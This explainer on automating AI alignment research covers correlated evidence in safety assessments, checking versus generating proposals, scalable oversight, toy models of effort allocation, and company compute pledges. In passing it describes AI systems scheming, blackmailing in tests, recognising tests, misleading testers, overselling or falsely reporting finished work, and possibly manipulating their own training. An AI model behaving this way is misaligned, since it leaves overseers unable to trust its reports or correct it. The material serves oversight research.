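Leike distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define how a bus looks. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Adding reviewers can average out random errors, but not errors that they all tend to make.

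Alignment has more of these tasks than capabilities research does, because developers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do something catastrophic by giving it the chance. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much a result on the stand-in reveals about the real thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this judgement can go wrong. It almost stopped blackmailing people in tests but still behaved badly in unfamiliar situations, which researchers discovered with a broader test.

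The other hard task is combining many results into one estimate. This would be simple if the results were independent, but they share methods and assumptions, so their errors are likely to be correlated. The combined estimate can therefore be badly wrong even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

Dividing the work into crisp tasks for AI and fuzzy tasks for people doesn't avoid the problem, because crisp tasks are full of small fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript. A reader who replied to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that an agent that writes the software for an experiment also chooses what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that double-checking all of these choices would be impractical.

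### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent $N$ has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent $N+1$ isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how training shapes an AI's character. If the theory is wrong, all ten could fail together.

The numbers below are invented, to illustrate how much this matters. Suppose developers start out believing that there is a 20% chance the new agent is scheming. Each of ten studies comes out "safe" with probability 0.9 if the agent is sound, and with probability 0.3 if it is scheming. All ten come out "safe". If $L$ is the probability of that happening with a scheming agent, the chance that the agent is scheming is

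$$P = \frac{0.2\,L}{0.2\,L + 0.8 \times 0.9^{10}}.$$

If the studies are independent, $L = 0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, and $P$ is about four in a million. Each study divides the odds of scheming relative to soundness by three, so ten studies divide them by 59,049.

Now add a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case each study comes out "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent is scheming. Then

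$$L = 0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.035,$$

and $P$ is about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times higher. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the studies could never have detected a schemer. Running more of them hardly helps:

| Studies, all "safe" | Chance of scheming if they are independent | With a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
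| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

An eleventh study of the same quality that didn't depend on the assumption would lower the risk to about 0.8%, which ninety more studies that also depend on it couldn't do. Halving the doubt about the assumption would lower the risk to about 1.2%. Developers who know about a shared assumption therefore have good ways to reduce the risk from it.

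People judging the research may not know which papers could be wrong for the same reason. The connection is obvious when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. It is harder to see when the agents that produced them share biases from the same reward model, or when the human reviewers share biases of their own. A group of papers can also be dependent even if every pair in it is independent. And the connections can change suddenly. Suppose many studies assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If a new agent learns to do that, they all become unreliable at once.

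Developers could instead ask an agent to pick the few studies that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to trace. But picking them is another fuzzy task, so developers would have to trust the agent's judgement.

### Are AI mistakes harder to spot?

Human research contains shared errors too, so the objection matters mainly if automated research would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that it would be.

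The most important reason errors could go unnoticed is *optimisation pressure*. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Human scientists also want approval, but nobody adjusts their brains thousands of times to get more of it from the same reviewers. The remaining mistakes may also be *alien*, meaning unlike those people make. For example, a model can sometimes work out who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model being tested might recognise an AI-written test by signs that no human reviewer would think to check.

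The agents' work is also more correlated than that of a community of people, and there is more of it, which makes the connections between pieces of evidence harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow, built on concepts unlike any that humans use.

These are reasons to expect a problem, not measurements of one, and the last applies only to systems well beyond today's. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many errors in current AI research fairly easily, although the errors seem to get worse as tasks get harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the same pattern in everyday use, with AI systems overselling their work, leaving out problems and claiming to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

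In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, reviewers rejected both AI-written papers, but each reviewer had already answered the same question in their own research, which makes bad work much easier to recognise. In a real alignment programme, the agents would be working on questions that nobody had answered, so the rejections are weaker evidence that people would notice errors there.

Mistakes would also spread further once agents designed the measures of success. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people chose the score that the agents tried to raise. If an agent proposed a score with a hidden flaw, the flaw would affect every later study that used that score.

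### Why later research might not correct the mistake

Science usually survives bad judgement because somebody eventually finds the mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give it up. Physics corrects its mistakes more reliably than psychology because its hypotheses are easier to test.

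Leike expects alignment to benefit from the same process. Transformer reports that he thinks researchers can improve their safeguards a little with each new model, so they don't have to be right the first time. The record so far supports him. Claude Mythos 5's recklessness got past Anthropic's tests and caused real incidents, but Anthropic could then measure and reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that this process needs failures that people can survive and learn from. An overly optimistic assessment would lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI, and they might discover the mistake only through a catastrophe. Both views can be right about different stages. Iteration works while a model that slips through can do only limited damage, as has been true of every model so far, but it stops working when a model could do irreversible harm or prevent people from correcting it. Success before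 that point shows that developers can repair faults they have seen, but it gives much less evidence that their assessments are well calibrated, because until then a wrong assessment does only limited damage.

### Is checking easier than doing?

The objection challenges Leike's claim that evaluating an alignment idea is easier than coming up with one. If he is right, people could recognise a good proposal from an AI system even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. Leike made the same claim about academic research in general, including alignment, in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He also argues in his 2022 post that if people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, they can't safely adopt proposals from other humans either, and this argument is hard to dismiss.

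In the forum discussion of that post, one commenter replied that checking is not easier when the main danger is that the author is optimising for the checker's approval, because picking the proposals that look best to a reviewer also picks those best at fooling the reviewer. A defender of Leike's view answered that it depends on the field, and that in mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good answers far more easily than they find them. The critic agreed, but thought this held only because those fields already have precise concepts. Even in physics, checking becomes hard when nobody has precisely formulated the thing being checked, and alignment doesn't have such formulations yet.

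The defender replied that recognising a precise formulation is itself easier than inventing one. That seems right, but recognising one may still take a long time. Another commenter pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard. People had to discover the main ways of attacking ciphers before they could tell a good cipher from a bad one, and the commenter guessed that designing AES took about a tenth as much work as learning what to look for. Even now, nobody has proved that AES is secure. On this view, developers who ask AI for alignment proposals before they know how to judge them have skipped most of the work.

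Someone else in the discussion tried to quantify the gap between looking right and being right. Suppose that, among all possible documents of a certain length, $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and $2^{100}$ of those would work. A promising proposal chosen at random would then have a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of working, and selecting further for looking promising would not improve the odds. The defender objected that the same argument would imply that humans can't write good proposals either, though they sometimes do. The critic replied that people who write proposals know how they arrived at them, so they can trust the process as well as the result.

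This is a good answer, and Carlsmith develops it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent anything so elaborate. If Bob were a superintelligence, the detail and consistency would be no reason to believe him. Developers know less about how an AI arrives at a proposal than about how a colleague does, so the AI's proposal can be harder to evaluate than the same proposal from a person.

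Leike evidently replied in the discussion and conceded part of the point. He thought people without AI help probably couldn't reject every bad proposal, though he wasn't certain this would be true of the first useful systems. Rejecting many good proposals would be acceptable, since more computing power would produce more of them. He hoped people could catch the bad ones with AI help in finding flaws, so the claim depends on whether that help works.

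### Starting with the research that people can check

Asking whether evaluation is easier than generation may be too general a question. Carlsmith's split between empirical and conceptual research is part of a finer division into three domains, according to how people judge the work:

| Domain | How people judge the work | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | A clear, quantitative measure improves | Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy or reward hacking |
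| Normal science | Experiments, testable predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a model |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Identifying threats, devising overall strategies, writing safety cases |

Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Work can also become normal science later, as some early theories about deceptive AI did once models became capable enough to experiment on.

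This division is why his plan starts by automating the checkable kinds. He is also somewhat reassured that companies will spend heavily on learning to evaluate fuzzy work, because they need to do so to sell AI for business strategy or drug discovery. But he thinks the commercial solutions might arrive too late, or come from more powerful systems that are more likely to scheme.

The overall safety assessment doesn't fit neatly into this order. Each study in it may be normal science, but deciding what the studies show together is partly conceptual, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for an alignment MVP without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues think that people may get even this assessment wrong, and that later ones will be harder.

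The agents that repaired ten common faults in August 2026 were doing work that people can check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites the argument by Bowkis and colleagues but argues that this task avoids the danger, because people judge each fix by benchmarks they chose in advance, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone. Leike makes a similar case for other areas. He thinks researchers can already measure progress on production alignment with automated audits and on control with automated attacks, and that elsewhere they could write a scoring guide and refine it until it was hard to cheat.

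That is a fair answer for measurable faults, but Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic's summary of the work adds that automated audits are only a proxy for real-world misalignment, and that the repairs may have damaged abilities nobody measured. A benchmark can show whether the score went up, but someone still has to judge how much the score matters, so choosing the benchmark is itself a fuzzy task.

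Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the measurable area. One is to train a model on the faults of earlier generations to predict which new faults the next generation will have. The other is to automatically turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. The predictor would be least reliable for faults unlike any that came before, and the test-builder needs an example to start from.

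### Training AI to do the tasks that people can't check

Since people can't train an agent directly on judgements they get wrong, Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining options.

One approach is to train the agent on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill generalises. For example, developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can check. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict something else. Nobody will notice, because the only way to find out is to judge the experiments it designs, which people can't reliably do.

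Some people hope that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will produce good judgement in general, and the fact that models already write well may seem to support this. Bowkis and colleagues think writing is a poor example, because people can tell good writing from bad and so can train models on it directly.

Carlsmith suggests studying generalisation by experiment. If people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that models can generalise to level 3 too. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2, and the step that matters most, from work people understand to work they don't, may be unlike the earlier ones. The method also fails if the model is deliberately misleading its testers. People would then need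 to know something about its internal reasoning.

The other option is *scalable oversight*, in which people use AI to judge work they couldn't judge unaided. They might break a question into smaller ones, or have two AI systems debate the answer while a person decides who won. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques can extend human judgment very far. A large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how they divided the work or how many debates they heard. But he thinks that matching top human experts is substantially easier than supervising a superintelligence.

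Bowkis and colleagues find two problems with breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions. First, some of the smaller questions are still fuzzy. Experts could disagree, for example, about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment. Second, existing methods have no good way to combine correlated answers. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so the claim is true if every step is. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities, and in the ten-study illustration a person could judge each study correctly and still get the combined result wrong by a factor of thousands.

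In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his team focused its scalable-oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. The team doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from careful reasoning, which would make them poor practice for the tasks that do. Leike thinks developers may be able to compensate by letting agents try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Repetition would catch results that came from luck, but not a mistaken assumption that every repetition shares.

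Researchers can at least test these methods where someone knows the answer. Carlsmith proposes withholding recent string-theory results from an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can recover them with its help. He also suggests planting subtle errors in philosophical arguments to see whether AI help lets people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for whole collections of papers, in which one team uses AI to hide errors and another uses AI to look for them. They would also like an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly, and would score the agent by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies. This would leave fewer connections to trace, but an assumption that all the original papers shared would probably survive, and the agent would score higher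 for keeping it.

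## How should effort be divided if the claim might be true?

If patches only have to hold until AI can take over alignment research, people need to produce the first AI researchers they can trust and ways to check those researchers' work, but they don't need to work out how to align a superintelligence. Clymer draws this conclusion in his essay on replacing human safety researchers.

Researchers have to choose their projects now, before anyone knows whether the claim is true. If AI does take over alignment research, the years people spent on aligning superintelligence themselves may turn out to have achieved little. But people who spent those years training AI to do the research will have prepared a replacement that is never used if AI can't take over.

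### Clymer's case for preparing a replacement

Clymer still wants safe superintelligence in the end, because he expects the most capable systems to pose the most extreme risks. But like Carlsmith, he prefers an indirect route, in which people first build weaker systems that are easier to evaluate, and those systems then work out how to make superintelligence safe.

That argument shows only that people should hand over the work at some point. Until then, they could still give their AI successors a head start by working on superintelligence safety themselves. Clymer thinks they mostly shouldn't. His first reason is that if AI agents ran at ten times human speed, they could do five years of human work on making superintelligence safe in only six months.

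Clymer calls this calculation naive. It counts a single agent, but a developer could run many. A hundred copies would do 500 researcher-years of work in the same six months, though each copy would still have only five years of consecutive thought.

His second reason is that the AI agents will have the systems they need to align in front of them. People who prepare today have to guess what those systems will be like, so an hour of their work may be worth much less than an hour of AI work later. He also expects a series of hand-offs, each to a more capable system, so research on making the first one safe would help with the rest. This is his weakest reason, because it assumes that later hand-offs will resemble the first. Vaniver's objection that each level of capability brings its own kinds of problems counts against it.

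Based on the rate of progress he saw in February 2025, Clymer expected developers to be able to make a strong case for a hand-off in a couple of years, around early 2027, if they had to.

### The head-start objection

Clymer himself raises the main objection. People may have several years before the hand-off, while the AI agents may have only a few months after it. If most of the hard problems come after the hand-off, people should use those years to work on them. Clymer accepts that AI could advance this quickly, so he wants some people to work on superintelligence, but he doesn't expect such rapid progress.

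A head start helps little with repairing faults that developers can measure, since Anthropic's agents already beat the best human proposals for such repairs within hours. It helps more with conceptual work, which AI will probably learn to do last. Conceptual work often advances one idea at a time, so a developer can't shorten it much by buying more computers. If a theory takes ten years of consecutive thought and the agents have only five, a head start of several years could decide whether anybody finishes it.

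People also need some of this understanding to use the AI's help. In a forum debate about OpenAI's plan, one participant argued that AI can do humanity's "alignment homework" only if people are already in a position to do it without AI. On this view, AI can automate a process that people can describe in detail, such as writing papers and scoring them as a conference would, but nobody can describe how to make science better. AI can also propose solutions, but this helps only if people know how to judge them. If alignment needed ideas from outside machine learning, a company would have to recognise them and be willing to change course, and more AI labour wouldn't guarantee either.

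Taken literally, this argument is too strong. People might be able to solve a problem in fifty years but not in five, and then an AI that only worked faster would make the difference. The participant granted that speed matters. The argument is still a good reason for people to improve their own judgement before the hand-off, and some work on superintelligence helps them do that.

Effort can also come too early. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that people will try to automate safety research just before AI systems are good enough to do it, and waste time that a slightly better model would have saved. The same worry applies to the head start, since a researcher could spend a year on a theory that a later model could produce in an afternoon. Carlsmith declines to say how people should divide their time between automating safety work and doing it themselves.

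### What each side would pay for

The UK AI Security Institute researchers who worry about convincing but mistaken research have set out a programme for the work that comes before the hand-off. Most of the projects that Bowkis and colleagues propose need questions that ordinary judges get wrong but whose answers somebody knows. One source is questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else. Another is research that appeared after a model's training data ends. With such questions, researchers could:

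- give agents the records of a finished research project, including its meeting notes, drafts and code, and see whether they continue it as well as the people did;
- ask agents to predict events that are correlated with each other, which tests directly whether they can combine evidence without counting it twice;
- have people solve finished problems outside their own field with help from agents, and vary how the team divides and reviews the work, to find out which arrangement most often gets the right answer;
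- train models on several kinds of checkable work and see which kind makes them better at finished research problems. Weaker models may suit this best, because their training data ends earlier and leaves more results to test them on.

They would also fund research on why skills transfer between tasks and on oversight methods that can combine correlated judgements. Researchers could start on any of this with today's models.

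Leike recommends a narrower target for alignment teams. He told Filan that machine learning in general will become very good at designing and running experiments automatically, so an alignment team adds most by automating the rest of the job, such as choosing a direction, having ideas and deciding what to do after finishing a paper. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at much the same things, so his advice still looks sound three years later.

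Carlsmith would prioritize automated empirical research, and use it to improve the ways of checking conceptual work. He suggests a way to test even forecasts, which normally can't be checked for years. Researchers could build a simple simulated society, have AI and people predict what will happen in it, and then run it forward. Empirical alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. That could change if ordinary pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from text, turned out to produce schemers, because researchers would then have to run many versions of that compute-intensive stage.

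Carlsmith thinks conceptual work by people is still useful in the meantime because it helps them choose a strategy, rank empirical projects and strengthen the safety case for the first AI researchers. His order of work follows from a shortage of time. If people could hold back AI development indefinitely, he would probably go as far as possible with the labour they trust most, which would be human for a while.

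Those who favour a head start would put more money into problems that nobody can yet test. Carlsmith's examples include defining agency precisely, saying what it would take to defend a model against backdoors, and working out how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't proved. Another argument for funding this work is that AI will help least with it. Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking that they built a system correctly, from *validation*, checking that they built the right system. One writer on automated alignment expects even partly aligned AI to help with verification, but doubts that it could help much with validation, because somebody has to ask whether the system has the right objective at all.

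It is hard to check whether effort has been divided well, and nobody will find out soon. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research, and dividing resources among its directions, in the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable.

### A toy model

A small calculation can at least show what the choice depends on. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a team has 100 researcher-years to spend. It can spend them on A, the work needed before AI takes over, or on B, the work that AI might do later. Both must succeed. If a task gets $E$ researcher-years, it succeeds with chance $1-e^{-E/50}$, so the first 50 years raise the chance from zero to 63% and the next 50 raise it only to 86%. If the team spends $a$ years on A, and AI later adds $M$ years to B, the chance that both succeed is

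$$P = \left(1-e^{-a/50}\right)\left(1-e^{-(100-a+M)/50}\right).$$

If AI adds 500 years of work on B, which is what a hundred copies would do in Clymer's six months, B is almost certain to succeed whatever people do. The team should then spend all its time on A, and the chance that both succeed is 86%. If AI adds nothing, the two tasks are equally hard and the team should spend 50 years on each. Each task then has a 63% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 40%.

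Now suppose the team thinks these two cases are equally likely.

| Human effort on A | Success if AI adds 500 years | Success if AI adds nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 63% | 40% | 52% |
| Two-thirds | 74% | 36% | 55% |
| All | 86% | 0% | 43% |

The best share of effort for A is about two-thirds, which gives a 55% chance. Putting all the effort into A does worse than splitting it as if AI would never help, because a team that relies completely on AI has nothing if the help doesn't come.

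The same method works for other odds. Let $q$ be the chance that AI adds nothing. The best division is the one at which another year on A would raise the overall chance of success as much as another year on B, which happens when

$$e^{-a/50} = q\,e^{-(100-a)/50}, \quad\text{so}\quad a = 50 + 25\ln\frac{1}{q},$$

up to the limit of 100. (This treats B as certain to succeed when AI helps, which is very nearly true with 500 extra years.) A team that is 75% confident in AI's help should spend about 85 years on A and keep 15 for B. It should spend everything on A only if it puts the chance of getting no help below about 13.5%, or roughly one in seven. So someone can think Clymer is probably right and still want some people to work on superintelligence now.

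### What the toy model leaves out

In the model, AI labour either arrives or doesn't, but it could also arrive and produce mistaken research. If agents produced convincing but mistaken research on B, the team would believe it had 500 extra years when it had none, and if A failed, a scheming system could be in charge of the work. If human effort on B helps people notice such mistakes, the model undervalues it.

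A and B also overlap, which could be a reason to put more effort into either one. Clymer expects work on the first hand-off to help with later ones, which favours A. But people may need to understand how a superintelligence could go wrong before they know what to test for in the first AI researchers, in which case early work on B would make A easier.

Researcher-years aren't interchangeable. A hundred copies of an AI working for five years supply 500 researcher-years but only five years of consecutive thought, and a specialist in the theory of agency might contribute little to an experiment on coding agents. A team's best division of effort also depends on what everybody else is doing. If nearly the whole field is working on A, one more researcher may do more good on B, whatever the best division for the field as a whole.

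The team in the model also chooses only once, while real teams can change their plans as evidence arrives. That favours keeping a small group on whichever kind of work would take longest to restart. This is probably the conceptual work, since an organisation can hire machine-learning engineers faster than it can rebuild an abandoned line of theory.

Finally, the model assumes that AI labour will go to alignment once it exists. But someone has to decide that, and it may well be a company with other uses for the labour.

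### Would companies spend AI labour on alignment?

When Leike first proposed the plan, he admitted that AI might automate capabilities research before it contributed much to alignment. He thought this was very likely to happen anyway, so he concluded that building an alignment MVP wouldn't change the overall pace. Alignment researchers would still be in a race, even if they didn't cause it. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up work on capabilities and one in which it speeds up work on safety. He is most afraid that the capabilities loop will take off while safety still depends on people, who are slow and scarce.

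A forum essay from 2025 argued that companies might never really try the plan, even though Google DeepMind and Anthropic both rely on some version of it. AI companies assign only a small percentage of their employees to alignment. The author asked why, if it will make sense to assign most human-level AIs to alignment, it doesn't make sense to assign most employees to it now. The companies usually answer that they have to stay competitive. The author expected them to give the same answer later, because the first company to build human-level AI would have a rival only a few months behind.

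Companies could reply that today's models are far from dangerous but human-level AI would be close to it, so they will change their priorities as the danger grows. The author, who considered these companies already reckless, found this hard to believe and thought that a company intending to put safety first later could prove it by doing so now.

The best answer came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that the share of resources spent on alignment may matter less than the total amount. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment today and still spends 5% when it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce will have grown enormously, perhaps by enough to keep up with a harder problem. The reader also thought a shortage of computing power might slow capabilities research more than alignment research. But spending more on alignment would still raise the chance of success.

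The toy model can show how much this matters. Suppose it were certain that AI could supply 500 researcher-years, but the company gave only part of them to B.

| Share of AI labour spent on alignment | Years added to B | Best human effort on A | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 52.5 years | 42% |
| 6% | 30 | 65 years | 53% |
| 20% | 100 | 100 years | 75% |
| 100% | 500 | 100 years | 86% |

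If 1% of the AI labour goes to alignment, the team is barely better off than with no AI, while at 20% it gets most of the benefit. But with 10,000 copies instead of a hundred, AI would supply 50,000 years of labour, and 1% of that would be 500 years. The reader's argument holds if AI labour becomes this plentiful and alignment doesn't get harder at the same rate. It fails if each advance in capabilities makes B more difficult, because the other 99% of the labour would be producing those advances.

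A company with good intentions could also drift into neglecting alignment. An early critic of OpenAI's plan imagined a researcher whose AI assistant doubles the speed of alignment work. A slightly larger model might make the work ten times faster, every model so far has been safe, and the assistant finds no problem, so the researcher builds the larger model. Each such step seems to help alignment but also advances capabilities. The critic added that an assistant able to help with alignment might also help to cure diseases or cut poverty, which would put companies under enormous pressure to make it more powerful.

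### The 20% pledge

The main precedent for promising computing power to alignment is discouraging. OpenAI's Superalignment team was to have 20% of the company's computing power and four years for its work, but it lasted less than one year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never came close to getting this share. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

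The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more.

In practice, the team received an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When it asked for more computing power between reviews, managers routinely refused. The team did publish research, including an early study of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Most sources said things got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned, but one said the problems had existed from the start.

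Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach that emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing more than theories about how to make future ones safe. This approach is close to putting nearly all effort into A, but it doesn't necessarily include preparing for a hand-off.

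According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI has said that it still upholds the commitment, apparently by counting safety work outside that team. One critic objected that, as far as they knew, everybody, including people at OpenAI, had understood the promise as applying to Superalignment.

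### What companies report now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. It included a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports from that snapshot that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

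The 6% is the company's own estimate for a single week, so it can't be used to judge the trend. It may understate the effort that goes into safety, since alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Still, it somewhat supports the forum essay's premise that alignment is a minor activity even at a company that talks about it often.

Unlike the 2023 pledge, Anthropic's numbers are not a commitment, but outsiders can check them more easily. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor measures like these. It also expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together.

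OpenAI's recent spending has gone to monitoring, which helps to catch misbehaviour in its current systems but doesn't produce research on aligning their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and that its new monitoring would add about 20% to its computing costs. The match with the figure in the 2023 pledge is a coincidence. Monitoring is part of the effort to keep patched systems safe enough to use. The spending shows that a company will accept a large cost for safety when the danger is immediate, as it was after the attack on Hugging Face. A participant in the forum debate on OpenAI's plan had made a similar point about Google, which accepts something like a 10% loss of speed for security.

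### Slowing down

Carlsmith thinks extra time would be valuable even if alignment research is successfully automated. He thinks automation would relieve some of the pressure to hold back AI development, since AI could do the safety work quickly. But he considers it extremely dangerous to attempt a huge amount of automated alignment research during an explosion in AI capabilities.

The toy model gives a rough idea of how valuable a slowdown would be. Suppose the 100 researcher-years come from fifty people working for two years, and a slowdown gives them a third year, for a total of 150. If there is an even chance that AI will help, their best chance of success rises from 55% to 71%, with about 92 of the 150 years going to A. Moving from an equal split to the best split of the original 100 years raised the chance by only about three percentage points. The extra year also helps if AI turns out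 to be no use, raising the chance of success from 40% to 60% with an equal split. Slowing down therefore partly answers the head-start objection, because it gives people more years for both kinds of work.

In 2026, the heads of the leading companies began to call for slower AI development. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. The calls came days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon told NPR that people don't yet know how to control AI systems safely, or whether they will find out in time if the companies keep racing. Amodei said slowing down is worthwhile "so long as we use the time we gain well".

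Dividing effort well means moving computing power as well as people, and that power must be taken from other uses. The economist Li Gan models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the model, a company divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any advance can be delayed. If extra safety research takes power from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes power from capabilities research, they arrive later, which gives safety research more time but also exposes people to the risks of each stage for longer. Taking power from customers is better if they will gain a lot once development is complete, because slowing capabilities research would delay that gain.

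In Gan's baseline, shifting computing power from customers to safety early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. The best rule that Gan tested, which also cut capabilities research, lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on the assumption that computing power reliably produces safety knowledge, which critics of automated alignment doubt. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and checked the output personally.

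Gan also examines pledges under the simplest rules, which fix safety's share in advance. Pledging a share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside under these rules, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Leike's admission suggests that automated alignment research may usually fall under this exception, because a system that does it well can probably do capabilities research too.

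If companies did promise to move computing power away from capabilities, outsiders would need a way to check that they had. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals. In their example, an agreement cuts capabilities research from 66% of computing power to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers. They think a basic version of this scheme would be too easy to cheat, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points, the audits could easily confirm a cut from 66% to 20% but might miss the disappearance of a safety budget as small as Anthropic's.

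Some people doubt the companies' motives. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many of the companies' worries about safety are sincere, but that commercial interests also matter because cheaper rivals threaten the leading companies. Carlsmith has a related worry that companies could use the idea of automated alignment research as cover for dangerous work on capabilities, or that the idea could make people complacent about how much they still have to do themselves. He thinks people should guard against this, but that it doesn't affect whether the idea is right.

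Those rivals also limit how much time one company can gain by itself. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American models. If a leading company used its systems only for alignment for the six months in Clymer's calculation, open-weight developers could overtake it before it finished. An agreement among American companies would not bind these developers, many of whom are in China, so Amodei has also called for international cooperation.
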